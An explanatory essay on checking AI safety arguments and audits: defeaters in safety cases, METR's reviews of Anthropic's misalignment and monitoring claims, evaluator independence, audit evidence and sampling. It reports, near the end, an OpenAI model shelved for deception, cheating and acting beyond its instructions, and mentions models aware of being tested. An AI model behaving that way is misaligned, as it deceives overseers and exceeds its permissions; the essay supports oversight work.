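A competent reviewer with good access still needs a way to find the weak step in a long document. Developers increasingly set out their reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It has a main claim at the top, smaller claims that are supposed to establish it, and evidence at the bottom. The reviewer can work through it in four steps:

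1. Write out the main claim and every claim beneath it as sentences that could be false.
2. List the assumptions that the developer states, then add those that each step needs but nobody has stated.
3. Write defeaters for each step. A defeater is a specific reason why the step could be wrong.
4. Look for evidence that would rule out each defeater, and record the result.

Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute call this approach eliminative argumentation. Confidence in the main claim grows as people rule out reasons to doubt it, so another favourable test adds no confidence unless it removes a doubt. The engineers call these reasons defeaters and distinguish three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion might not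 follow even if the claims and evidence supporting it are sound.

Suppose the clinic's main claim is "No patient who needs care the same day will wait until the next day because the system replied instead of a nurse." It supports this with a test in which the system recognised all 100 urgent messages in a sample, and with a rule that a nurse reads every alert within five minutes. The doctor might write these defeaters:

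| Step in the argument | Defeater | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system recognises urgent messages, because it caught 100 out of 100 | A sample of 100 is too small to reveal rare mistakes | Undermining | A test on 1,000 urgent messages |
| A nurse reads every alert within five minutes | One alert last Sunday waited 50 minutes | Rebutting | The alert records for the past three months |
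| If both claims are true, no urgent patient will wait | Some patients become urgent after a harmless first message | Undercutting | A check of old conversations that began harmlessly |

A system that misses 3 per cent of urgent messages has a 0.97¹⁰⁰ chance of catching 100 in a row, or about 5 per cent. The test therefore makes a miss rate above 3 per cent unlikely, but a system with a 1 per cent miss rate would pass more than a third of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many urgent messages arrive and what happens to patients whose messages are missed. The undercutting defeater is more serious because testing more single messages cannot address it. It concerns the assumption about first messages, which neither of the clinic's supporting claims mentions.

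Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study how engineers justify confidence in critical systems, recommend keeping defeaters and the answers to them in the safety case. Later reviewers can then see which doubts someone considered and why they were dismissed. A defeater can be mistaken, for example if last Sunday's alert was a drill. A developer may accept a small remaining doubt but should say so. Counting defeaters can mislead, because ruling out two of a clinic's three defeaters doesn't make it two-thirds safe.

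Companies' arguments may not yet be precise enough for this approach. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are mostly too general to confirm or disprove. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity, would rather have outsiders form their own hypotheses about the risks and gather evidence for or against them. The two approaches can work together. If a reviewer can't think of any observation that would count against a claim, the developer should rewrite it before anyone tries to verify it.

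### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains an argument of this kind. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it runs to 186 pages and covers February to July. One part concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

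Anthropic's argument has eight numbered claims. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. It thinks they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment, and that it has considered the right threats. The report includes a review by Claude, the family of models it assesses, so the reviewer has a stake in the result.

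The outside review is more informative. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage but did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions after the company commented.

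Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But they reached that conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, the training meant to give a model the intended aims. This table sets their reasons beside Anthropic's, although the two don't match exactly:

| Possible reason for thinking the risk low | Anthropic's position | METR's assessment |
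|---|---|---|
| The models aren't capable enough | Strong covert capabilities are unlikely | Limited capabilities were the main reason to agree |
| The models don't have dangerous aims | Severe, general and undetected misalignment is very unlikely | The report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" |
| Safeguards would catch a misaligned model | Safeguards would probably prevent several kinds of catastrophe | Monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested |

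The reasons matter because they determine how long the conclusion will last. Better alignment training might carry over to the next model, but limited capability won't if that model is more capable. If METR is right, the conclusion depends on the assumption that Anthropic's models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe unnoticed, and Anthropic should expect that assumption to fail at some point. Its register would need a warning sign set well below the level of capability at which the danger begins. Anthropic acknowledges that its models' covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

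METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This criticism is more basic than disagreeing with the rating, because a method that would produce a "low" rating whether the risk was low or high provides little evidence that the risk is low.

Anthropic's list of claims suggests how this could happen. The company supports its claim that severe, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the training of the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Anthropic thinks each argument alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

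Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer begins with a 20 per cent chance that a model is misaligned, or odds of 1 to 4. Two independent pieces of evidence, each five times as likely if the model is aligned, would reduce the odds to 1 to 100, a chance of about 1 per cent. If the second repeats the first, the odds fall only to 1 to 20, or about 5 per cent. If both depend on the model behaving in tests as it does elsewhere, and it doesn't, the chance could still be 20 per cent. Real assessments may have this kind of shared flaw. In March, METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 was that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the alignment assessment. Anthropic lists the same possibility among the limitations of its August report.

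METR based its judgment about monitoring on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. Someone who read only that report would therefore have thought too highly of the safeguards, with no way to tell from the text. METR didn't publish the examples in its review, but it did tell readers that the missing evidence makes the safeguards look weaker. Anthropic had also misjudged a safeguard before, and disclosed in the same report that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological dangers.

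Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply to each of METR's criticisms. Its comments on a draft led to small changes of wording and clarification, but they were not a public answer to the finding that its evidence was far from adequate. The review was also limited because its three authors checked Anthropic's argument against Anthropic's own account. If the internal report contained a false statement, for example about which systems the company monitors, they had little chance of discovering it.

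### Better access and more redactions

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. As Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site, the company announced on 15 October that six METR staff would be able to use internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment team. It also provided them with company hardware and a place to work, and gave up any veto over publishing their risk analysis.

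METR used extensive private data for two reports published on 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated R&D. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

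The redactions led to questions in the British parliament. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied to a House of Commons committee on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and had estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. White said the redactions protected commercial secrets that could speed up other developers, and refused to give the committee the redacted information. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

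METR had less access for its October review, which had no redactions, than for its November assessment, which had many. The November terms are better for finding hidden assumptions, because METR had far more access and could look for evidence that Anthropic hadn't chosen to put in a report, but the redactions make it harder for outsiders to check METR's reasoning. METR's October conclusion depended mainly on the models' limited capabilities, so the faster progress makes it more fragile.

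### What the European code requires

Anthropic agreed to these reviews voluntarily. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to have outside evaluators test any model that could pose systemic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The evaluators must be qualified and independent, and the developers must also test the model themselves. Developers must give the evaluators enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission.

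The code lets a developer assess a risk without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe in that respect as a suitable model already assessed. The second is when the developer has searched early and still can't find qualified evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In its report to the EU's AI Office, the developer must include any available reports from outside evaluators or explain why it used none.

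After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, again except for similarly safe ones. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's conditions for testing and publishing.

These provisions deal with access and retaliation better than many private contracts would. But they mainly require outsiders to evaluate the model, and a hidden assumption may lie outside the model. An evaluator could measure a model's knowledge of biology accurately and never learn that the developer's monitoring misses half its internal traffic. A developer that wants its assumptions examined should also ask someone to review the safety case.

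### Can reviewers be independent if the developer chooses them?

A developer that chooses and pays its reviewers can look for lenient ones, and reviewers who want more work have a reason to be lenient. Refusing payment solves only part of the problem. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. But it could no longer do much of its work if companies stopped giving it access.

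*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank has no power to remove its supervisors.

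METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is merely friendly. It said in May that Anthropic's argument didn't support its conclusion, and in October, when Anthropic could have vetoed the review, that the evidence on misalignment was far from adequate. METR also reported in October that OpenAI had not been monitoring a class of its runs. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in October, and a company can tolerate a lot of criticism from a reviewer who agrees that the risk is low. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to release.

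Friendship and dependence also need different remedies. A reviewer with friends at the company can disclose those friendships, and METR can assign someone else. Dependence is harder to remove, because the developer controls the reviewer's access. The developer could sign a multi-year contract that it can't cancel over an unwelcome finding, or let a regulator or an independent trust choose the reviewer. Either would answer part of Gyges's objection, but the reviewer would still have no legal power to stop a release.

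Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge whether their conclusion was reasonable. A company would then find it harder to get away with hiring a lenient evaluator. This is a good approach where the evidence can be published, but Anthropic's November redactions removed much of what outsiders would need. A second reviewer, chosen by somebody else and given the same private access, could check METR's judgment without making the secrets public.

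Hiring only people with no connection to the industry would keep developers' friends from reviewing their work, but the reviewers might be less competent, since many people who understand these systems have worked with the companies that build them. The clinic can find an independent expert more easily, because many emergency doctors have never met its director. It could ask a medical association to name one, pay the fee in advance and let the doctor send the findings directly to the chair of the board.

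## How auditors check that the exercises took place

The clinic's outside doctor judges whether patients will be safe when no nurse reads their messages. An auditor checks only whether the clinic did the work it claims to have done. For example, the auditor might check whether the doctor received the raw trial results before writing the report.

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (International Organization for Standardization, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and comparing it with audit criteria. Audit criteria are requirements worded so that evidence can show whether the organisation met them. The auditor can be the organisation itself, one of its customers, or an independent body such as a regulator.

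Premortems and debates are harder to audit than a bank balance because they are mostly conversation, which leaves no record unless someone makes one.

### Turning advice into audit criteria

Much of the published advice on AI risk is too loose to audit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, with a Playbook of suggested actions. Four parts of the Playbook, two in NIST's *Govern* and two in NIST's *Map*, bear on hidden assumptions:

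| Part | Suggestion |
|---|---|
| GOVERN 2.1 | Manage testing separately from development, which may counter groupthink and sunk costs |
| GOVERN 4.1 | Encourage effective challenge through separate lines of defence, model audits or red teams |
| MAP 1.1 | Understand and document assumptions about the system's purpose, uses and risks, and the limitations they bring |
| MAP 1.2 | Use a diverse team to bring implicit assumptions into the open, and document who was on it |

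NIST is revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards, so an auditor who takes criteria from the Playbook should note its version date.

Many of the suggested actions begin with "Establish policies", and a company can establish a policy without following it. GOVERN 4.1, for example, recommends policies that "promote effective challenge of AI system design, implementation, and deployment decisions". An auditor can confirm that such a policy exists, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether it promotes effective challenge.

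Suppose the online shop from the earlier examples adopts this suggestion before raising its refund agent's limit from $100 to $500. It could replace the suggestion with four criteria:

| Criterion | Evidence | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least five working days before the decision, a reviewer who doesn't report to the project's head receives the plan, the assumption register and the raw trial results | The access log of the shared folder | The reviewer received only the slides |
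| At least two days before the meeting, the reviewer files written objections, each naming the assumption it challenges | The dated file | The objections appear only in the minutes |
| Before the director decides, a named person answers each objection with a change, a test or a reason | The replies, and whatever ticket or test result they cite | "We discussed this" |
| Before the new limit takes effect, the director signs a record that lists the objections still open and explains why the shop is going ahead | The signed record and the agent's settings log | The limit went up first |

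The five days are arbitrary, but the auditor needs some number. Requiring a minimum number of objections would be a mistake, because a reviewer with too few good ones would invent bad ones. If the reviewer has none, a signed list of what they examined is enough. The shop should also settle the criteria before the work starts, so that it knows which records to keep. A weak challenge could still meet all four criteria, so they show that a challenge took place but very little about its quality.

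The Safer Agentic AI Foundations come closer to what an auditor needs than the Playbook does, because they pair each requirement with the evidence an organisation must produce for it. Watson, Hessami and colleagues (2024) issued them as a working paper, *Guidelines For Agentic AI Safety Volume 1*. The Foundations have no legal force, but a company could use the same layout for its own policies.

### Certified management systems

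ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. According to iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, it covers risk, impact assessments, documentation, internal audits and management reviews. India adopted the text unchanged in 2024, according to the foreword to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2024), and a European edition followed in 2026.

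*ISO 42001 for Internal Auditors* summarises the standard's clause on internal audit as requiring the organisation to check that its system meets both the standard and its own policies, and that staff put the system into practice. So although the standard doesn't prescribe premortems or devil's advocates, the shop's internal auditors have to look at the four criteria if the shop writes them into its AI policy.

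According to Standards Australia's *Spotlight on*, organisations can follow ISO/IEC 42001 privately or pay an outside body to assess them, but the standard itself does not cover certification arrangements. A companion standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), covers auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and how long an audit should take. The rules on time matter because an auditor with two days will accept documents that they would test if they had ten.

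A certificate shows that a management system met the standard within a stated scope. To find out whether the shop held a premortem before raising the limit, a customer would need to ask for the audit criteria and findings.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, proposed that a company's own auditors follow a system through development, before anyone outside can examine it. The framework has five stages: scoping, mapping, artefact collection, testing and reflection. In the third stage, the auditors list the documents that the project should have produced and look for them, much as an auditor would look for the records of a premortem. Raji, Smart and their colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, acknowledged that internal auditors may share their employer's interests. However, internal auditors have better access than outsiders, who had very little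 in 2020.

### Four kinds of evidence

An auditor can interview people, inspect records, watch the work or repeat it. ISO requires audit evidence to be verifiable, and some of these methods meet that requirement much better than others.

Interviews are quick but provide weak evidence. A manager who says the team did a premortem in March may be telling the truth, but would be embarrassed to say anything else. Interviews are more useful for learning where to look next. For example, if the manager mentions that the meeting took place in the canteen, the auditor learns that there is no room booking to look for.

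Records are stronger evidence, though how strong depends on who produced them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its *Auditing Standard No. 15*, since renumbered, treats a company's internal records as more reliable when the company has effective controls over how it produces them. At the refund shop, an automatic log of each review is better evidence than a spreadsheet that the head of customer service fills in from memory on Fridays.

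A document from outside the company may still be unreliable if it reached the auditor through the company. Amendments published in the Federal Register (2024) require financial auditors to evaluate the reliability of outside information that a company supplies electronically. In October 2025, PCAOB staff issued examples of how to do this under the current standard, *AS 1105*. An AI auditor can easily do the equivalent. If the clinic hands over the outside doctor's report as a PDF, the auditor can ask the doctor for another copy and compare the two.

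An auditor who sits in on a premortem can see whether people write before they talk and whether the project manager goes first. But people follow procedures more carefully when an auditor is in the room, and one well-run meeting is poor evidence of how others are run.

Reperformance, in which the auditor repeats a procedure and compares the result with the recorded one, is usually the strongest kind of check. For example, the auditor could repeat the shop's test of its order database by paying a refund and immediately requesting it again, which takes five minutes. Reperformance would also have exposed the false assumption behind Anthropic's test-environment incidents, which was that the machines were offline. An auditor who only read the prompts would have believed this, but trying to open an outside web page from the machines would have shown that it was false.

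Nobody can repeat a premortem under its original conditions, because the participants remember what they said and may now know whether the plan failed. The auditor can repeat the tests that came out of it but has to rely on records of the meeting itself.

### What each practice should leave behind

A team that has really done one of these exercises will usually have left traces in several places, some of them by accident.

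| Practice | Records to expect | A useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption register | Every dated version, with owners, test results and review notes | Changes to the register against changes to the system |
| Premortem | Invitation, attendance list, each person's notes, the combined list and the decision on each item | The number of notes against the number of people present |
| Devil's advocate | Appointment, written objections and replies | When the advocate received the plan against when the group decided |
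| Dialectical inquiry | Both plans, the reversed assumptions and the members of each group | The date of the rival plan against the date of the debate |
| Structured dissent | Private judgments, minority opinions, replies and any appeal past the manager | The promised date of each reply against the actual one |
| Red team | Signed charter, access logs, findings, replies and any order to stop | What the charter allowed against what the team tested |
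| Independent expert review | Contract, disclosure of interests, list of material supplied, drafts and final report | The developer's copy against the expert's |

Tickets, the entries in the software a team uses to assign and track tasks, are among the best records. If a premortem led to an extra test, somebody probably opened a ticket for it within a few days. People open tickets to get work done, seldom with an auditor in mind, so a ticket marked "added after Tuesday's premortem" is more convincing than a page of tidy minutes.

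Individual notes are useful to an auditor even if they are anonymous. If six people met and left six notes, each in a clearly different style, that is decent evidence that everyone wrote something.

A team may have held a good premortem on a whiteboard and then erased the notes. Without a record, the auditor can't confirm that the meeting took place, but shouldn't conclude that it didn't. The auditor should report "We could not verify this", and the team can photograph the whiteboard next time to keep a record.

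### Following one decision from end to end

In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one decision through all its records to test whether they connect. Reading each type of record separately can make a company look better than it is, because the register can be up to date, the objections can have replies and the minutes can be signed even if none of them had anything to do with the decision.

The auditor should choose the decision, preferably at short notice, because a company asked to suggest one will suggest its best. It also helps to work backwards from the running system, which is harder to tidy up than a folder of documents. At the refund shop, the auditor could do this:

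1. Find the entry in the settings log where the agent's limit changed to $500, and note who changed it and when.
2. Open the approval that the entry cites.
3. List the objections mentioned in the approval and read the reply to each one.
4. Trace each reply to the ticket, test result or changed document that it relies on.
5. Check whether the team reopened the affected assumptions in the register, such as the bank's ability to reverse a mistaken refund.
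6. Interview the people involved, one at a time.

Suppose the log shows that an engineer raised the limit on Monday and the director signed the approval on Thursday. The shop did the paperwork after it had acted. There could be an innocent explanation. For example, the engineer may have changed only a test copy of the agent on Monday, which the auditor can check in the same log.

The interviews should begin with open questions, before the interviewees reread the minutes. The auditor might ask, "What was the best argument against raising the limit?", because a person who attended a real debate can usually answer that. The auditor then compares the answers with the minutes. Some disagreement is normal, since people forget who said what within days. It is more worrying if several people describe the meeting in the same phrases, because they may have prepared together. It can also help to interview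 someone who should have attended but didn't.

A walkthrough covers one decision, so it can show only that the procedure worked or failed once. To learn how often it works, an auditor has to look at more records.

### Backdated files

A contemporaneous record is one made when the work was done rather than reconstructed for the auditor. Companies are tempted to reconstruct records. If a customer announces an audit for May and the policy required a premortem in March, a manager can write convincing notes in an afternoon.

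Auditors can catch many backdated records by checking file histories. Shared documents usually keep a list of versions, so the auditor can see whether a register grew over four months or appeared complete on 28 April. The date written inside a document is very weak evidence, and the creation date on someone's laptop is not much better, since anyone can reset the clock. Even the dates in Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to code, come from the author's computer, and the author can set them to any day. The auditor should prefer dates recorded by a machine that the author doesn't control, such as the server that received the file, the email system or last month's backup.

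Auditors can also find signs of backdating in a document's content. Notes dated March that refer to a model released in April need explaining, as do minutes dated March that list an employee who joined in May.

Odd dates can have innocent causes. Moving files to a new storage system can give them all the same creation date, and reusing an old template can make a document look older than it is. Late notes are also acceptable if they are labelled as late. A note marked "Written on 12 April from memory, premortem held on 28 March" is weaker evidence than notes from the day, but it is honest. If auditors treat every late record as an attempt to deceive, staff will learn to hide the dates.

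A company can make backdating harder by locking each meeting record after a short deadline, say three working days, and adding any later corrections as new entries. Financial auditors follow a similar rule for their own files. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), an earlier deadline for completing those files leaves less opportunity for improper alteration. A company could also send an outside party a hash of each record, a short string of characters computed from the file. The string reveals nothing useful about the contents, but even a one-letter change to the file would produce a different string. If the hash still matches the file later, the file existed when the hash was sent and hasn't changed since, though this doesn't prove that the meeting it describes took place.

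### Minutes written by AI

Detailed notes used to give auditors some assurance that an exercise took place, because inventing notes of a two-hour argument among six people, with half-finished thoughts and digressions, took nearly as long as holding the argument. A language model can now invent them in less than a minute and write each person's notes in a different style. The six recognisably different styles that looked like decent evidence earlier are therefore weaker evidence now, unless the notes also have reliable dates.

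Unintentional errors in the minutes may be more common than fabrication. Many teams let an AI assistant record their meetings and write the minutes. The assistant may turn "I think this is a terrible idea and I've said so twice" into "The team discussed potential concerns." It may also attribute an objection to the wrong person, or report an agreement that the group never reached. If these errors hide a real disagreement, an auditor could wrongly conclude that nobody challenged the plan.

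Developers can address both problems by keeping records made before the summary. Private judgments that people filed before the meeting are best, because the assistant had no part in them. The minutes should state which program wrote them, and each participant should have two days to correct them. If nobody has corrected any AI-written minutes in a year, an auditor can reasonably doubt that anybody reads them.

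Keeping the full recording would settle most disputes, but it may discourage dissent. The night nurse who was willing to contradict the director in front of four colleagues may not want to do it on a recording that lawyers could request three years later. For most meetings, written objections and corrected minutes are probably enough. A company could keep recordings of the few meetings where it decides whether to release a system, and tell people in advance that it will.

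### How many records to check

ISO notes that auditors generally rely on samples because their time is limited. A language model can now read all of the refund shop's review records and list those with a blank field. But someone still has to check records against other sources, such as the employee's shifts or the customer's messages, and that is slow enough to make sampling worthwhile.

The refund agent flags about 20 requests a day, and the employee is supposed to review each one and write down a reason. After 90 days there are about 1,800 records. The auditor first defines a defective record, perhaps as one with no reason, one signed by an employee who wasn't working that day, or one reviewed in less than 30 seconds, which would catch an employee who rushes through the queue.

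If a share p of the records is defective, the chance that a random sample of n records contains no defective ones is approximately

(1 − p)ⁿ

The auditor wants this to be no more than 5 per cent, so that a clean sample would be surprising if the records were bad. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The answer is 58.4 for p = 5 per cent and 28.4 for p = 10 per cent, which round up to 59 and 29. So if the auditor checks 59 random records and finds no defects, the shop can state with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of its records are defective. If the auditor checks only 29 and finds no defects, the shop can state with the same confidence that fewer than 10 per cent are defective.

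A clean result doesn't show that every record is sound. If 18 of the 1,800 records are defective, or 1 per cent, a sample of 59 has only a 45 per cent chance of including even one of them. A fairly good company can also miss out on a clean result. If 2 per cent of its records are defective, which is comfortably below the limit, the sample has a 70 per cent chance of containing at least one, and the auditor then can't give the clean result.

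If an auditor finds one defective record in 59, the sample supports only the weaker claim that fewer than about 8 per cent are defective. An auditor who had planned from the start to allow one defect would have needed 93 records to support the 5 per cent claim. Checking 59, finding one defect, and then checking another 34 in the hope of finding no more gives the developer two chances to pass. If 5 per cent of the records were defective, the developer would pass about 7.5 per cent of the time instead of 5. The auditor should choose the sample size and the number of defects allowed before opening the first record.

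#### Small numbers of records

The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole, which it often isn't. Suppose the shop received 40 written objections last year, and four of them never got a proper reply. With N records in total, D of them defective, the chance of missing every defect in a sample of n is

C(N − D, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A sample of 21 misses all four defects only if all four happen to be among the 19 objections that the auditor didn't read. The chance of that is

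(19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 4.2 per cent

With a sample of 20, the chance of finding none would be 5.3 per cent, so 21 is the smallest sample that gives at least a 95 per cent chance of finding one or more. The first formula gives a sample of 29.

But 21 is more than half of the 40 objections. If each takes ten minutes to check, reading the other 19 adds just over three hours, and the auditor then knows the answer instead of estimating it. Sampling makes no sense for a handful of premortems a year. An auditor who does sample can still read every record that concerns a load-bearing assumption, since a missing reply about the bank's ability to reverse payments matters more than one about the wording of an email.

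#### Where the sample comes from

All of this depends on choosing at random from a complete list. An auditor who picks three convenient days and reads everything from them learns mainly about those three days. A sample from the folder of completed reviews will miss any flagged request that nobody reviewed, so the auditor should sample from the list of requests that the agent flagged and look for the review of each. The auditor can also trace a second, smaller sample of reviews back to the flagged requests, to find reviews that somebody made up.

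The arithmetic doesn't protect against a careful forger either. If someone at the shop generated all 1,800 reasons with a language model, each record may look sound, and a larger sample would only contain more forged records. Comparing the reviews with customers' messages and shift records is a better defence, because the forger would have to make the false reviews agree with both.

### Levels of assurance

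How much an auditor can conclude also depends on the access the company allows and the time available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the most advanced developers. The last column below applies these levels to hidden assumptions, which the paper doesn't do.

| Level | Duration | Relevant access | Ready, as estimated in January 2026 | What an auditor might be able to say |
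|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Selected documents, written statements by the company, interviews with key staff | Already | "The documents we received describe a premortem, and nothing we saw contradicts them" |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Decision records, safety cases, past incidents, interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026 | "Staff held the required exercises before the releases we sampled" |
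| 3. High | Several years | Any system, process or decision, and continuing access to internal messages about safety | Possibly early 2027 | "We followed the major decisions as staff made them, and no required exercise was missing" |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Several independently chosen teams, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Possibly late 2027 | "The records are genuine, even if the company was trying to deceive us" |

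The dates for the two highest levels were based on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

An audit has to reach the second level before it is much use for checking premortems and dissent. At the first level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them. At the second, they read release checklists, escalation logs and decision records, and interview staff to compare practice with policy. This can catch sloppiness, but the auditors still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is deliberately deceiving them, so a company that carefully fabricated a year of notes could pass. METR's recent work at Anthropic had some of the access of these higher levels, though its reviews mainly concerned how dangerous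 the models were.

Brundage and colleagues also warn against judging a whole company by one part of it. A developer might hold a thorough premortem before releasing its best-known model but none before giving a more powerful version to its own staff. An auditor who looked only at the public release would accurately report that the exercise took place, but would miss that the developer skipped it for the internal release.

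An audit finding also depends on assumptions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state them and withdraw the finding when they stop being true. At the refund shop, a favourable finding might assume that the reviewer still reports to someone outside the project. If a reorganisation in July puts the reviewer under the project's head, the finding should lapse in July, even if the next audit isn't due until spring. Brundage and colleagues also think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. That seems right for a missing charter or set of replies, since either would take almost no effort to hand over.

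Brundage and colleagues estimate that the first level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, the second $1 million or more, and the third and fourth several million dollars a year, but they describe these figures as very uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits, although this doesn't make their argument wrong. An online shop will never buy any of these audits, but it could ask an accountant from another department to spend two days on the four criteria, one walkthrough and the 40 objections, and would learn most of what it needs to know.

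### Audit duties in law

Several laws already require audits of AI systems or the companies that run them, but they were mostly written to check other things. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that screen job applicants with automated tools to have had the tools independently audited for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. An employer could pass without anyone having asked whether the tool predicts the right thing, which nobody asked about the hospital algorithm.

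The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring this kind of check. The largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors examine whether the company met its duties under the Act, including the duty to properly assess the risks of its service and its recommendation algorithms. But the Act doesn't cover a developer merely because it trains a powerful model.

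The EU's AI Act imposes separate duties on those developers to evaluate their models and manage systemic risks. The code of practice described in the previous section is a voluntary way to meet these duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A developer that doesn't sign the code still has the duties but can propose other ways to show that it has met them.

California's frontier AI Act, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to hire any. It also requires quarterly summaries of staff reports, which an auditor could use to compare the dates of the reports with the dates of the replies.

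## How to tell whether the exercises exposed anything

The refund shop could meet all four of its audit criteria and still learn nothing. Its reviewer could receive the trial results five days early, file two objections about the wording of the refund email, and get a written answer to both. An auditor would find genuine records in the right order, but neither objection would have questioned the assumption that customers are as honest about a $400 claim as about a $40 one. Someone has to look at what changed afterwards and estimate what the team missed to find out whether the work exposed anything.

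### What changed because of a finding

The easiest thing to check is whether anyone changed a design, added a test or delayed a release because of a finding. Suppose the auditor sorts the shop's 40 written objections from last year by what the shop did about each one:

| What the shop did | Objections |
|---|---|
| Changed the design | 8 |
| Ran a new test, and the assumption held | 7 |
| Gave a reason and changed nothing | 21 |
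| Gave no proper reply | 4 |

The shop took no action on 25 of the 40 (62.5 per cent). The seven successful tests count as action because they gave the shop evidence for something it used to take for granted.

No percentage is right for every team. Some objections are mistaken, so a team that acted on all 40 would be wasting money or hearing only objections that are easy to satisfy. If a team acted on none for two years, it would probably be holding the meetings only to look diligent. The percentage is more informative if the auditor calculates it for load-bearing assumptions alone.

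The change also has to result from the exercise. An auditor can check whether the team opened the ticket for the change after the finding and mentioned the finding in it, and can ask the engineer what the team had planned to do before the finding.

A cancelled release is among the most visible consequences of testing. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

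Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra must have been expensive for OpenAI. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. A company is unlikely to give up a product like that to impress an auditor.

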